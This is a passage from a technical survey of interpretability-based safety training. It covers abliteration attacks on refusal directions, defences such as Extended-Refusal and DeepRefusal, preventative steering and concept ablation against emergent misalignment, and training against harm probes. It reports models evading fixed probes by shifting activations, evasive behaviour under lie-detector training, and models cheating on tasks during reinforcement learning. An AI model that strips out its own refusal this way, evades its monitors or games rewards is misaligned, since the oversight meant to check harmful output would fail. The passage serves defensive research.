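On this account, one direction does mainly control refusal, but a narrow set of prompts estimates it poorly. Computing the direction from many kinds of refusal would fix this. Yu and colleagues suggested something similar after ReFAT failed in Italian and in slang.

### Predictions for a model trained against one direction

If refusal has one shared signal, a trainer who removes a poor estimate of it leaves part of the signal intact. The model can learn to refuse using that part, and an attacker with a better estimate can then remove it. If refusal has several independent inputs, the model can learn to rely on the remaining inputs even when the trainer's estimate of one is perfect. In either case, the model may resist removal of the direction used in training and still fail when an attacker looks for a new one. Llama-2 did so after DeepRefusal, but that result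 is consistent with both explanations.

The two views differ on the remedy. If there is one signal, a better estimate of its direction should be enough, but if there are several inputs, training would have to remove several directions at once. Coalson and Hong's experiments favour the second remedy, since their training protected Llama-3 against the removal of ten directions together only when it kept removing the earlier ones. But training can also create new directions, so this doesn't prove that the original model had several. DeepRefusal also withstood an attack on independent directions after training against only one, which suggests that training can sometimes protect against the removal of directions it didn't target.

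Backup refusal mechanisms would help the defender at first, because removing the main refusal signal during training would bring them into use, and training could then strengthen them. They would also make weak tests misleading, because a model could still refuse after any one part was removed but fail to refuse after several were.

A model trained to refuse based directly on its separate representation of harm should resist jailbreaks that only weaken the refusal signal, but remain vulnerable to those that disguise the harm. Ablation-based defences are weak against requests hidden in code, which fits this prediction. Measuring the harmfulness direction before and after such training would be a more direct test, but nobody has done this yet.

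### Why refusal may be so concentrated

The repeated openings that Labunets links to fragile refusal could also explain why refusal is so concentrated in a single direction. If very different requests all get a reply that begins "I'm sorry", the model learns the same thing from the first word of each reply.

To make this precise, take N refusals and build a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and roughly measures how many directions share the variation. No row of E has more than one 1, so its columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are the numbers of times each token occurs. They add up to N. If the most common first token occurs c times, then

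stable rank of E = N / c = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

If 90 of 100 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/90, or 1.11. With ten equally common first tokens, it is 10. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common token, so if half begin with "I" and each of the rest begins with a different token, it is only 2.

The link to activations runs through the gradient. For a refusal whose first token is t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

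g = Wp − w_t

where w_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t, and Wp is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. A training step pushes the activation against g, and therefore towards w_t. If every refusal begins with the same token, every request gets a push towards the same vector. The lemma covers only the targets, however, and the model's predictions and earlier layers can change the stable rank of the updates, so Labunets measured what happened in OLMo-2-1B.

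A single training step towards refusals moved middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, and a step towards other text moved them the opposite way. These changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 for 60 prompts, close to that of the model's existing refusal activations. Other similarities were weaker. In the middle layers, the overlap between the directions of the changes and those of the existing refusal activations depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

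The model's released checkpoints give some idea of when the direction forms. Labunets found no usable refusal direction after pretraining but found one after supervised fine-tuning, and removing it had a larger effect at later stages. Pretraining may still contribute to the direction. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions taken from late in pretraining can steer the final model a little, though directions from later training work much better.

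To test the effect of varied openings, Labunets trained separate versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The versions learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used about equally often. By the lemma, 8 openings give a stable rank of 8, but 16 give only 13.3 because some token must start at least three of the 40 refusals. At the first checkpoint where each version refused at least 60% of the questions, more openings gave refusal activations a higher stable rank and made refusals harder to remove. Across all of training, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

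The prompts are the same for every version, so this experiment is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, but it is very small. If the rates come from the 40 training questions, the gap between 55 and 37.5 points is seven questions, which chance could produce. The model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment shows how a new kind of refusal forms on top of an old one. Labunets also tested removing only one direction. Spreading refusal over four directions would not stop an attacker who removed all four, and Labunets thinks that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

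### Extended-Refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, also blame short, formulaic refusals, but they change the whole reply. Their method, Extended-Refusal, trains a model to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. They trained on 4,289 harmful prompts with replies of this kind written by GPT-4o, plus 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

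For each model, they then computed candidate directions and abliterated the model with the one that reduced refusal most while at least 70% of replies stayed coherent. The table gives percentages, and the refusal rates are for 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusal, original training | Refusal, Extended-Refusal | Coherent replies after abliteration, Extended-Refusal | MMLU, Extended-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
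| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Extended-Refusal protects strongly against abliteration, and abliteration then does more damage to the model's other abilities than it otherwise would. Before abliteration, Extended-Refusal lowered MMLU by only 0.6 to 1.3 points.

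The refusal rates may overstate how much refusal survives, because the judge classified replies as safe or unsafe. An abliterated model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped would count as refusing. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar rates, but it also detects unsafe content rather than refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or test prefilling, which could take the model past the overview.

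They explain the result by the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which abliteration shrinks less after Extended-Refusal. On Llama-2, abliteration reduced this distance from 74.6 to 61.0 with Extended-Refusal and from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original model. But the original model still had the larger distance after abliteration, yet refused only 20.7% of requests. The distance therefore cannot be what keeps a model refusing, as one would expect if models represent harm separately from refusal.

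Labunets's work suggests another explanation. An extended refusal begins by naming the crime in the question, such as "Email spoofing", so the overview varies the first token as well as lengthening the reply. The overview also delays the decision to refuse, so the last token of the prompt, where attackers usually estimate the refusal direction, may carry less of that direction. If so, an attacker could look for it later, in the reply. Brugere and colleagues make the related objection that Extended-Refusal has been tested only against the standard estimate.

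Training one model on long refusals that all begin with "I'm sorry" and another on short refusals with varied openings would separate the effects of length and opening. A third model, trained on ordinary short refusals to the same prompts, would show how much of the protection comes from the extra refusal training. Neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues ran this comparison. In the DeepRefusal experiments, plain refusal training barely protected Llama-3-8B against ablation, so the form of the reply probably matters.

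Extended-Refusal has stronger results than Labunets, from larger models and real harmful requests, but Labunets explains more specifically why such training might work. Both change only the training text and need no adversary or estimate of the refusal direction. On Llama-2-7B, Extended-Refusal looks better than DeepRefusal, but the results are hard to compare. Abliteration left 7.3% of replies unsafe after Extended-Refusal training, while ablating a freshly computed direction succeeded 36.9% of the time against DeepRefusal. The attack on Extended-Refusal was weaker, since it worked on 79.3% of requests to the original model compared with 90.4% in the DeepRefusal tests, and the questions and judges also differed. Russinovich, reviewing this work, claims only that refusal spanning several directions takes more effort to remove, not that it will survive. A trainer could combine the approaches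 by using varied or extended refusals as the target replies in ReFAT or DeepRefusal.

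## Steering along harmful traits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted traits, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers, including suggestions of self-harm, to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

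ReFAT and similar methods train on good answers, but here the training examples contain the fault, and the trainer wants the model to learn the task without the trait that comes with it. Two methods from 2025 use a known direction to do this. Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, pushes the model towards the bad trait only during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Helena Casademunt and colleagues, removes directions linked to the trait during training.

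### Computing a persona vector and training with it

A persona vector is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, but it comes from the model's replies instead of the last token of the prompt. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes the procedure for an "evil" trait.

1. Ask the model each question twice, once with a system prompt that calls for evil behaviour and once with one that calls for helpful behaviour.
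2. Have another model judge the replies, and keep only the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each reply. The persona vector e is the mean for the evil replies minus the mean for the helpful ones.
4. During fine-tuning, add the vector to the activations at that layer, h′ = h + αe, and otherwise train on the flawed data as usual.
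5. Stop adding the vector when training ends.

The formula keeps e at its original length, so α = 1 already moves an activation by the full average difference between activations for evil and helpful replies. Kaczér and colleagues used α = 5 because smaller values prevented less misalignment and could make replies less coherent.

### Why pushing towards a trait can prevent it

Suppose one number measures how strongly the model shows a trait. The weights contribute w, which starts at 0, and steering adds s. Let t be the score that best fits the training data. With a squared-error loss,

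L = ½(w + s − t)²

the gradient with respect to w is w + s − t, so training settles at w = t − s. Once steering stops, the model's score is w alone.

| Situation | Best fit for the data, t | Steering, s | Score after steering stops, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data, no steering | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flawed data, steering towards the trait | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed data, weaker steering | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed data, steering away from the trait | 2 | −2 | 4 |
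| Good data, steering towards the trait | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the flawed data fit a trait score of 2 and steering already adds 2, the gradient is zero from the start, so the weights don't learn the trait and it is absent once steering stops. If the data fit a score of 0, the weights learn −2 to cancel the steering, and the model overshoots to −2 when steering stops. Steering towards sycophancy on data that contain none might therefore make the model needlessly contrary.

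ReFAT does the opposite of preventative steering. It removes a signal that supports the desired answer but still trains the model to give that answer, so the model learns to compensate for the loss and resist the disturbance. Preventative steering supplies the trait that the flawed data would otherwise teach, so the weights don't have to learn it. This doesn't make the model resistant to the trait, and someone could still bring it out by adding the vector to the finished model. To train resistance to malice, a trainer would steer towards malice while training on good answers, as in the last line of the table. Adding 2 to that model afterwards only brings its score back to 0.

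Experiments with related methods support this account. Inoculation prompting requests the bad trait in the system prompt during training, then drops the request. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), only prompts whose meaning fits the trait work, and they reduce the pressure to learn it by narrowing the gap between the model's initial behaviour and the data. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supplied the trait with a frozen low-rank adapter and removed it after training. A random adapter of the same size made little difference compared with no adapter, and an adapter carrying an unrelated trait helped less than one carrying the matching trait. The protection therefore comes mostly from supplying the right trait rather than from disturbing the model in general.

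Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, with and without steering away from the misaligned persona, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions. Averaged over three training runs, the rate was 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with it. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate, which was 15.5% to 19.4%. The one-number model predicts an increase, but the doubling is a coincidence because a misalignment rate is not a trait score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the result comes from a 7B model, openly harmful data and full fine-tuning, so it may not hold for larger models, subtler data or low-rank adapters.

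### Effects on emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four sets of flawed answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies, first without preventative steering and then with it. "General" questions are unrelated to the training data, and "same task" questions are new but similar to those in it.

| Training data | General, 7B | Same task, 7B | General, 32B | Same task, 32B |
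|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.1 | 51.6 → 51.3 | 4.2 → 0.0 | 56.7 → 46.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 3.9 | 40.8 → 0.6 | 31.3 → 0.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 → 0.2 | 51.7 → 29.7 | 35.4 → 0.4 | 64.3 → 3.2 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 → 1.8 | 16.8 → 6.2 | 40.8 → 1.2 | 25.3 → 2.1 |

Preventative steering removed nearly all of the general misalignment, an average reduction of 97% on the smaller model. Replies also became more coherent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effect is large and appears on all four datasets and both models.

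The method separates the trait from the task only for code. On the three kinds of advice, it also kept the models from learning much of the bad advice itself, especially at 32B. A developer whose data contain bad advice by accident would welcome this, but Kaczér and colleagues consider it a drawback because they had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model and want it to learn from the customers' data. Giving harmful advice is closer to the evil trait than writing insecure code is, so steering may supply both the trait and the advice, leaving the model little to learn.

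A simpler method did almost as well on the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94% and preserved performance on the narrow task. When the 32B model was trained on bad advice, however, 4.0% to 7.9% of its general replies were still misaligned with this method, compared with at most 1.2% under steering.

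### Effects on learning ordinary tasks

Steering did not stop the models from learning during supervised fine-tuning on harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues tested this on algebra problems with swapped operators, where scores were about the same with and without steering, and on questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. These tests measured performance on the task, not the trait, so they could not detect the overshoot that the one-number model predicts for good data.

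In reinforcement learning, however, steering with the evil vector kept the model from improving. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector present during training, accuracy ended at 66.0% for α = 1 and 38.3% for α = 5. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own replies, which it writes while the vector is disturbing it. If few of those replies are correct, there is little to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from the dataset, so steering doesn't change them. Inoculation prompting didn't reduce the gains from reinforcement learning, and accuracy ended at 91.0%.

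### Sycophancy, hallucination and refusal

In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi looked for side effects of training on harmless data. They recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests do not cover refusal. Tang's team trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, first without steering and then at strength 3.

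| Model | Attack success, sycophancy | Attack success, hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 11.9 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 14 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 → 48 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so that benchmark would have missed all of these changes.

Steering reduced the traits themselves far less than it did in the evil vector result. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest steering setting, sycophancy was still at 27.9% on Llama, 59.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% on Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination was at 94.6%, 77.3% and 70.0% respectively. The weaker effect may be partly due to the lower steering strength, which would let fine-tuning still build some of the trait into the weights. The tests also differ, since Tang and colleagues measured the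 trait that the data taught directly, while the main figures for the evil vector measure its spread to unrelated questions.

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusal more than hallucination. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have made the models refuse less, and steering may have prevented this. This may be because the vector partly represents answering when the model should decline. Steering would then supply that tendency, so the weights would not need to learn it. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran each setting once, without a random vector for comparison.

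The side effect was not always helpful. With sycophancy steering, attack success rose slightly on Llama, and the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that Qwen2.5-14B answered rose from 42% to 59%. Even with the hallucination vector, both Qwen models kept answering at least a quarter of those prompts while attack success on HarmBench fell close to zero, so checking only one safety benchmark could easily mislead a trainer.

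### Concept ablation fine-tuning

CAFT finds candidate directions using either principal component analysis, which gives the directions along which activations vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, which gives a dictionary of features. The trainer interprets the candidates, selects those that represent the unwanted concept, and projects them out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The finished model runs without this projection.

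In the one-number model, ablation deletes w, so the loss becomes ½(u − t)², where u is the model's contribution by other routes. No gradient reaches w, so it stays at 0 while u grows to 2. ReFAT relies on the same effect to make the model find another route to refusal. The CAFT trainer hopes the other route will be the narrow skill of writing insecure code, but if a different direction can also represent malice, the model can relearn the trait through it.

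*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with other methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The misalignment column gives the percentage of coherent replies to general questions that were misaligned. The task is writing insecure code, so a high score in the last column means the model learned to write it.

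| Training | Misaligned | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not reported | 39.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction blocked in the gradient, one pass through the data | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction blocked in the gradient, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

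CAFT with principal components removed most of the misalignment and kept about five-sixths of the gain in task success from fine-tuning. It worked much less well with sparse-autoencoder features. The CAFT figures lack a second misalignment measure reported for the other methods, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues probably took them from the original paper. Small differences between CAFT and the other methods may therefore reflect the set-up. Drake and Eberstadt put the original paper's reduction in misalignment at about tenfold on this coding model and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

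The method blocked a single labelled direction in the weight updates, but the rise from 0.6% to 3.3% with a second pass through the data suggests that models do learn the persona in other ways. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model learned to encode it along new directions.

Their own method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model without protection and finds the strongest single pattern in each weight update. It then discards that model, starts again, and removes this pattern from every gradient. Write G for the gradient at one weight matrix, and u and v for the pattern's output and input directions, each of length 1. The update uses

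G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

so training cannot strengthen the pattern, but the model can still use whatever it already represented along those directions. GRASP needs no labels. It assumes instead that the unwanted trait produces the strongest pattern, while the task is varied enough to spread over many weaker ones. If the task itself produced the strongest pattern, GRASP would block the task.

Drake and Eberstadt ran a CAFT-like experiment on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, using low-rank adapters and insecure code. Ablating one persona direction during training reduced general misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code nearly as often as with the random direction. They advise against removing the direction when the data are openly harmful, citing the experiment in which steering away doubled misalignment.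 That result doesn't support their advice, because the weights can still learn more of the trait along the same direction when a vector is subtracted, whereas ablation deletes whatever they add there. When they ablated the direction from a finished 32B model trained on the bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. They did not try ablation during training on those data.

### Misleading correlations and wrongly chosen directions

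The same methods can apply whenever training data link a task to something irrelevant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on financial advice from Reddit, selecting posts so that 70% leaned politically right. The model's chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Ablating the directions that GRASP had found during training, as CAFT would, lowered it only to 0.459, while GRASP itself lowered it to 0.397. GRASP also gave the best financial advice of the fine-tuned models, scoring 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, so in this experiment skipping fine-tuning would have given both better advice and a lower chance of right-leaning answers.

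*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) directly tests the effect of blocking the wrong sparse-autoencoder features while fine-tuning a small model of medical text. Blocking features that represented artefacts of the records improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them less accurate.

A direction can also represent the right kind of trait but be wrong for the training data. Drake and Eberstadt computed misaligned-persona directions from models trained on four kinds of flawed data. After they adjusted for differences in spread, the closest pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, and the others were between 0.03 and 0.12. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model did not remove misalignment from the medical-advice model. A trainer who ablates a direction found in an earlier failure could therefore fail to prevent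 the next failure.

Preventative steering with a single evil vector, computed from prompts alone, worked on all four of the datasets that Kaczér and colleagues used. This kind of steering needs a vector that brings out the trait somehow, while ablation has to cover the particular directions along which the model would otherwise learn it. Similarly, an imprecise refusal direction is often good enough for steering but not for removal.

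### Comparisons and use in practice

Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine set-ups where the data taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Of the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs on average. CAFT did less well, and a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions did worst. Their own adapters did better than all of these, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell by how much.

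Of these methods, inoculation prompting has seen the most practical use. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The misalignment arose when models learned to cheat on their tasks during a developer's production reinforcement learning. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompting is used in frontier deployments. A prompt is easier to add to an existing training system than a vector, and the mathematics experiment suggests that it interferes less with reinforcement learning.

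However, prompting works badly for traits the model cannot or will not show on request. Riché and colleagues tested three such traits, including a newly invented cipher and hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three cases. Prompting can also hide a trait instead of preventing it, since later prompts that resemble the original request, or even negate it, sometimes bring the trait out.

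### Training a model to tolerate steering

An earlier method trains resistance to steering vectors, for a different reason. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, wanted to steer deployed models towards caution without making their ordinary replies worse. Their method, KL-then-steer, adds a random steering vector v during training and penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts:

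min over θ of E[ KL( P_θ(· | x; v) ‖ P₀(· | x) ) ]

Here P_θ(· | x; v) is the steered model's distribution over next tokens for prompt x, P₀ is the original model's distribution without steering, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The vectors contrast concepts such as crime or anger with harmless ones such as tennis. Unlike in the one-number model, the weights cannot cancel the vectors by learning a fixed offset, because the vectors' strength varies at random between negative and positive values. The model has to become less sensitive to the vectors on ordinary prompts. Steering still affects its replies to jailbreaks, which Stickland and colleagues attribute to the difference between jailbreaks and the training prompts.

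On Llama-2-7B-chat, steering at strength 0.5 after this training reduced jailbreak success from 20.3% to 17.7%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.53 to 6.43. Without the training, steering at the same strength gave a jailbreak success rate of 19.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.05. Adding separate safety fine-tuning lowered jailbreak success to 13.5%, but that fine-tuning alone lowered it to 14.3%. Stickland and colleagues claim a 44% reduction for their best combination, but the drop from 20.3% to 13.5% is about a third. Steering the trained model with vectors for a new purpose, reducing sycophancy, also made it choose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct one more often.

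*STR* (2026) pursues the same aim by training a replacement for one component at the steering layer. Using vectors that strengthen a preference for accepting correction, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests on unseen datasets from 42.5% to 14.4% for Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% for Gemma-3-12B.

KL-then-steer comes close to a guided adversary for traits, but it draws its vectors at random and trains almost entirely on harmless prompts. A stricter version would train on good answers while activating whichever harmful sparse-autoencoder features did the most damage. Nobody seems to have published such a method. Existing methods that use these features, such as CAFT, remove them. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting selected features to zero in a finished model left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning with the features at zero reduced it to 0%. Only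 the second procedure changed the weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of removing the features from the effect of further training.

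## Training against representations that probes locate

CAFT and preventative steering change activations along a chosen direction while the model learns from text. The training objective can also include the activations themselves. This requires a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from an activation. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples, and its decision boundary separates activations that represent harmful content from those that don't.

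Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe's reading both as a penalty in the loss and to choose which replies a model should prefer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) turns such readings into rewards for reinforcement learning, to reduce hallucinations. Other methods, such as ReFAT, leave the representation alone and train the model to behave well when that representation is disturbed. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a simple version, which adds random vectors at layers where the model has proved vulnerable and trains the model to give its original answer anyway.

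*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, relies more heavily on probes. Its models start out answering harmful requests, and the probe supplies the only training signal to stop, with no example refusals.

### One linear test or several

Let h be the activation of one token in a reply. A linear probe computes

z(h) = wᵀh + b

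and flags the token if z is above zero. The boundary is flat, so the probe fails when harmful content lies on both sides of harmless content. Suppose harmless tokens sit near 0 on some axis and two kinds of harmful token sit at 5 and −5. No single threshold separates them, but two tests do: z₁ = h − 3 and z₂ = −h − 3. The token at 5 scores 2 and −8, the token at −5 scores −8 and 2, and a harmless token at 0 scores −3 on both.

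In more dimensions, the region where every test gives a negative score is called a polytope. The researchers mainly used 16 tests and applied them to ReLU(Eh + e) instead of h, so the boundary can curve. Fitting the tests requires a harmless token to pass all of them and a harmful token to fail at least the one assigned to it.

The model then trains on its own replies with the loss

L = (average over reply tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h))) + β KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ)

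where the sum runs over the tests. The KL term penalises drift from the original model's predictions P₀ on ordinary conversations. In the example, the token at 5 adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the sum. It adds nothing once both scores are −1 or lower, which means anywhere between −2 and 2. The loss doesn't prescribe where in the region an activation should go.

### Why the probe has to keep changing

Training for harmlessness goes as follows.

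1. Fit the probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails.
2. Give the current model eight harmful and eight harmless prompts and let it write replies.
3. Score each reply token at layer 19 and update low-rank adapters to reduce the loss, keeping the probe fixed.
4. Run the BeaverTails replies through the changed model and refit the probe, starting from its current weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times in all.

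Step 4 addresses the main objection to this kind of training, that a model can keep a behaviour while changing what the probe reads. The developer would then have an unsafe model and a detector that no longer works. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), training with a lie detector produced honest models in some settings and evasive ones in others, depending on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration and the strength of the KL penalty. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) is unsure whether such methods would do more good than harm in frontier models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

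The Zurich and Tübingen researchers saw this evasion when they left out step 4. For example, if harmful replies average 2 on the probe's scale and harmless ones average −2, shifting every activation by −4 changes the averages to −2 and −6. Every reply then passes, although the model writes exactly what it wrote before. The measured activations of both groups shifted together in this way and stayed separable, but those of the harmful replies crossed the boundary to the harmless side. The probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

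A refitted probe would put its boundary at −4, so the shift would have no benefit. In the experiments, the updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the activations changed.

Even with refitting, the model can lower the loss in three ways. It can write harmless replies, represent harmful and harmless text alike (which INSEP's separability term encourages along one direction), or represent its own harmful replies differently from the harmful text in BeaverTails. Step 4 doesn't directly prevent this last evasion, because the labelled replies never change and the model didn't write them. The trainer therefore has to check the model's behaviour separately.

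### Results for harmful requests

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and an abliterated Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives average harm scores from 0 to 1 on 40 requests. For each method, the researchers considered only the training steps that kept at least 95% of the starting model's performance on three benchmarks, and chose the one with the least harm on a separate set of requests.

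| Model and training | Direct request | GCG | Prefilling | Abliteration, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | not reported |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Fixed polytope | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
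| Llama-3-8B, released | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.09 → 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, abliterated | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | not reported |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Fixed polytope | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.17 |

Updating the probe matters far more than its shape. The updated polytope probe did better than the updated linear probe on direct requests to both models, but when the researchers refitted the probes from scratch at every step, the linear probe did better on Llama (0.10 against 0.22). On Mistral, changing the number of tests from 1 to 64 made little difference.

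The GCG column is a weak test because GCG lowered the harm score of both starting models and left the released Llama almost unchanged. Its suffixes are optimized to produce a compliant opening, which the starting models already give without them.

Prefilling is more informative, since it raised the released Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59. With the updated polytope, the score under prefilling was only 0.07, probably because the abliterated model begins its own training replies by complying and the loss covers every later token. The model would then learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, much as models do when DeepRefusal trains them on harmful openings.

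However, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' replies to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, broke down into repetition or nonsense. All of these replies score low on harm. The researchers acknowledge that their objective doesn't specify what a good reply looks like.

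The usual check for side effects could miss the same problem. The models refused at most 6% of 250 harmless XSTest questions, but a model that has stopped refusing could still respond badly by answering a harmless question about explosives with a recipe. Benchmark scores suffered moderate damage at most. Llama's IFEval score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with either updated detector, while its MMLU and GSM8K scores held steady or rose.

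### Abliterating a model that does not refuse

Abliteration changed the updated models' scores by at most 0.07, while it raised the released Llama's by 0.67. But Heretic, the tool used for the attack, picks the edit that leaves the fewest refusals. When a model almost never refuses, there are few refusals to remove, so counting them can't distinguish a damaging edit from a useless one. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for the edit that makes replies most harmful, or fit a probe and steer along its direction.

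The researchers similarly warn that their GCG and prefilling results cannot establish security, because they did not adapt these attacks to the defence. Earlier work has found that attacks optimised against such defences can get past them. The researchers call their results a promising proof of concept.

The harm scores also vary more than their two decimal places suggest. On the same 40 direct requests, the Llama model trained with the updated linear probe scored 0.22 in the main evaluation and 0.35 when measured before abliteration. These scores differ by 0.13, so a change of 0.07 is well within that variation.

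### What newly fitted and held-out probes can read

If training had destroyed a model's representation of harm, probes could no longer monitor the model for harm. To test this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models and measured how well the probes ranked harmful replies above harmless ones. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the starting models. The researchers conclude that training against probes does not necessarily prevent a developer from monitoring the model afterwards.

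There is good evidence that these models still represent harm in text, but it doesn't show that a probe would catch a model that had learned to evade it. Models trained against fixed probes kept answering harmful requests, and new probes detected harm in them equally well, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The labelled texts also came largely from existing datasets or from the starting models, so a probe could score well on them even if the trained model represented its own harmful replies in some unusual way.

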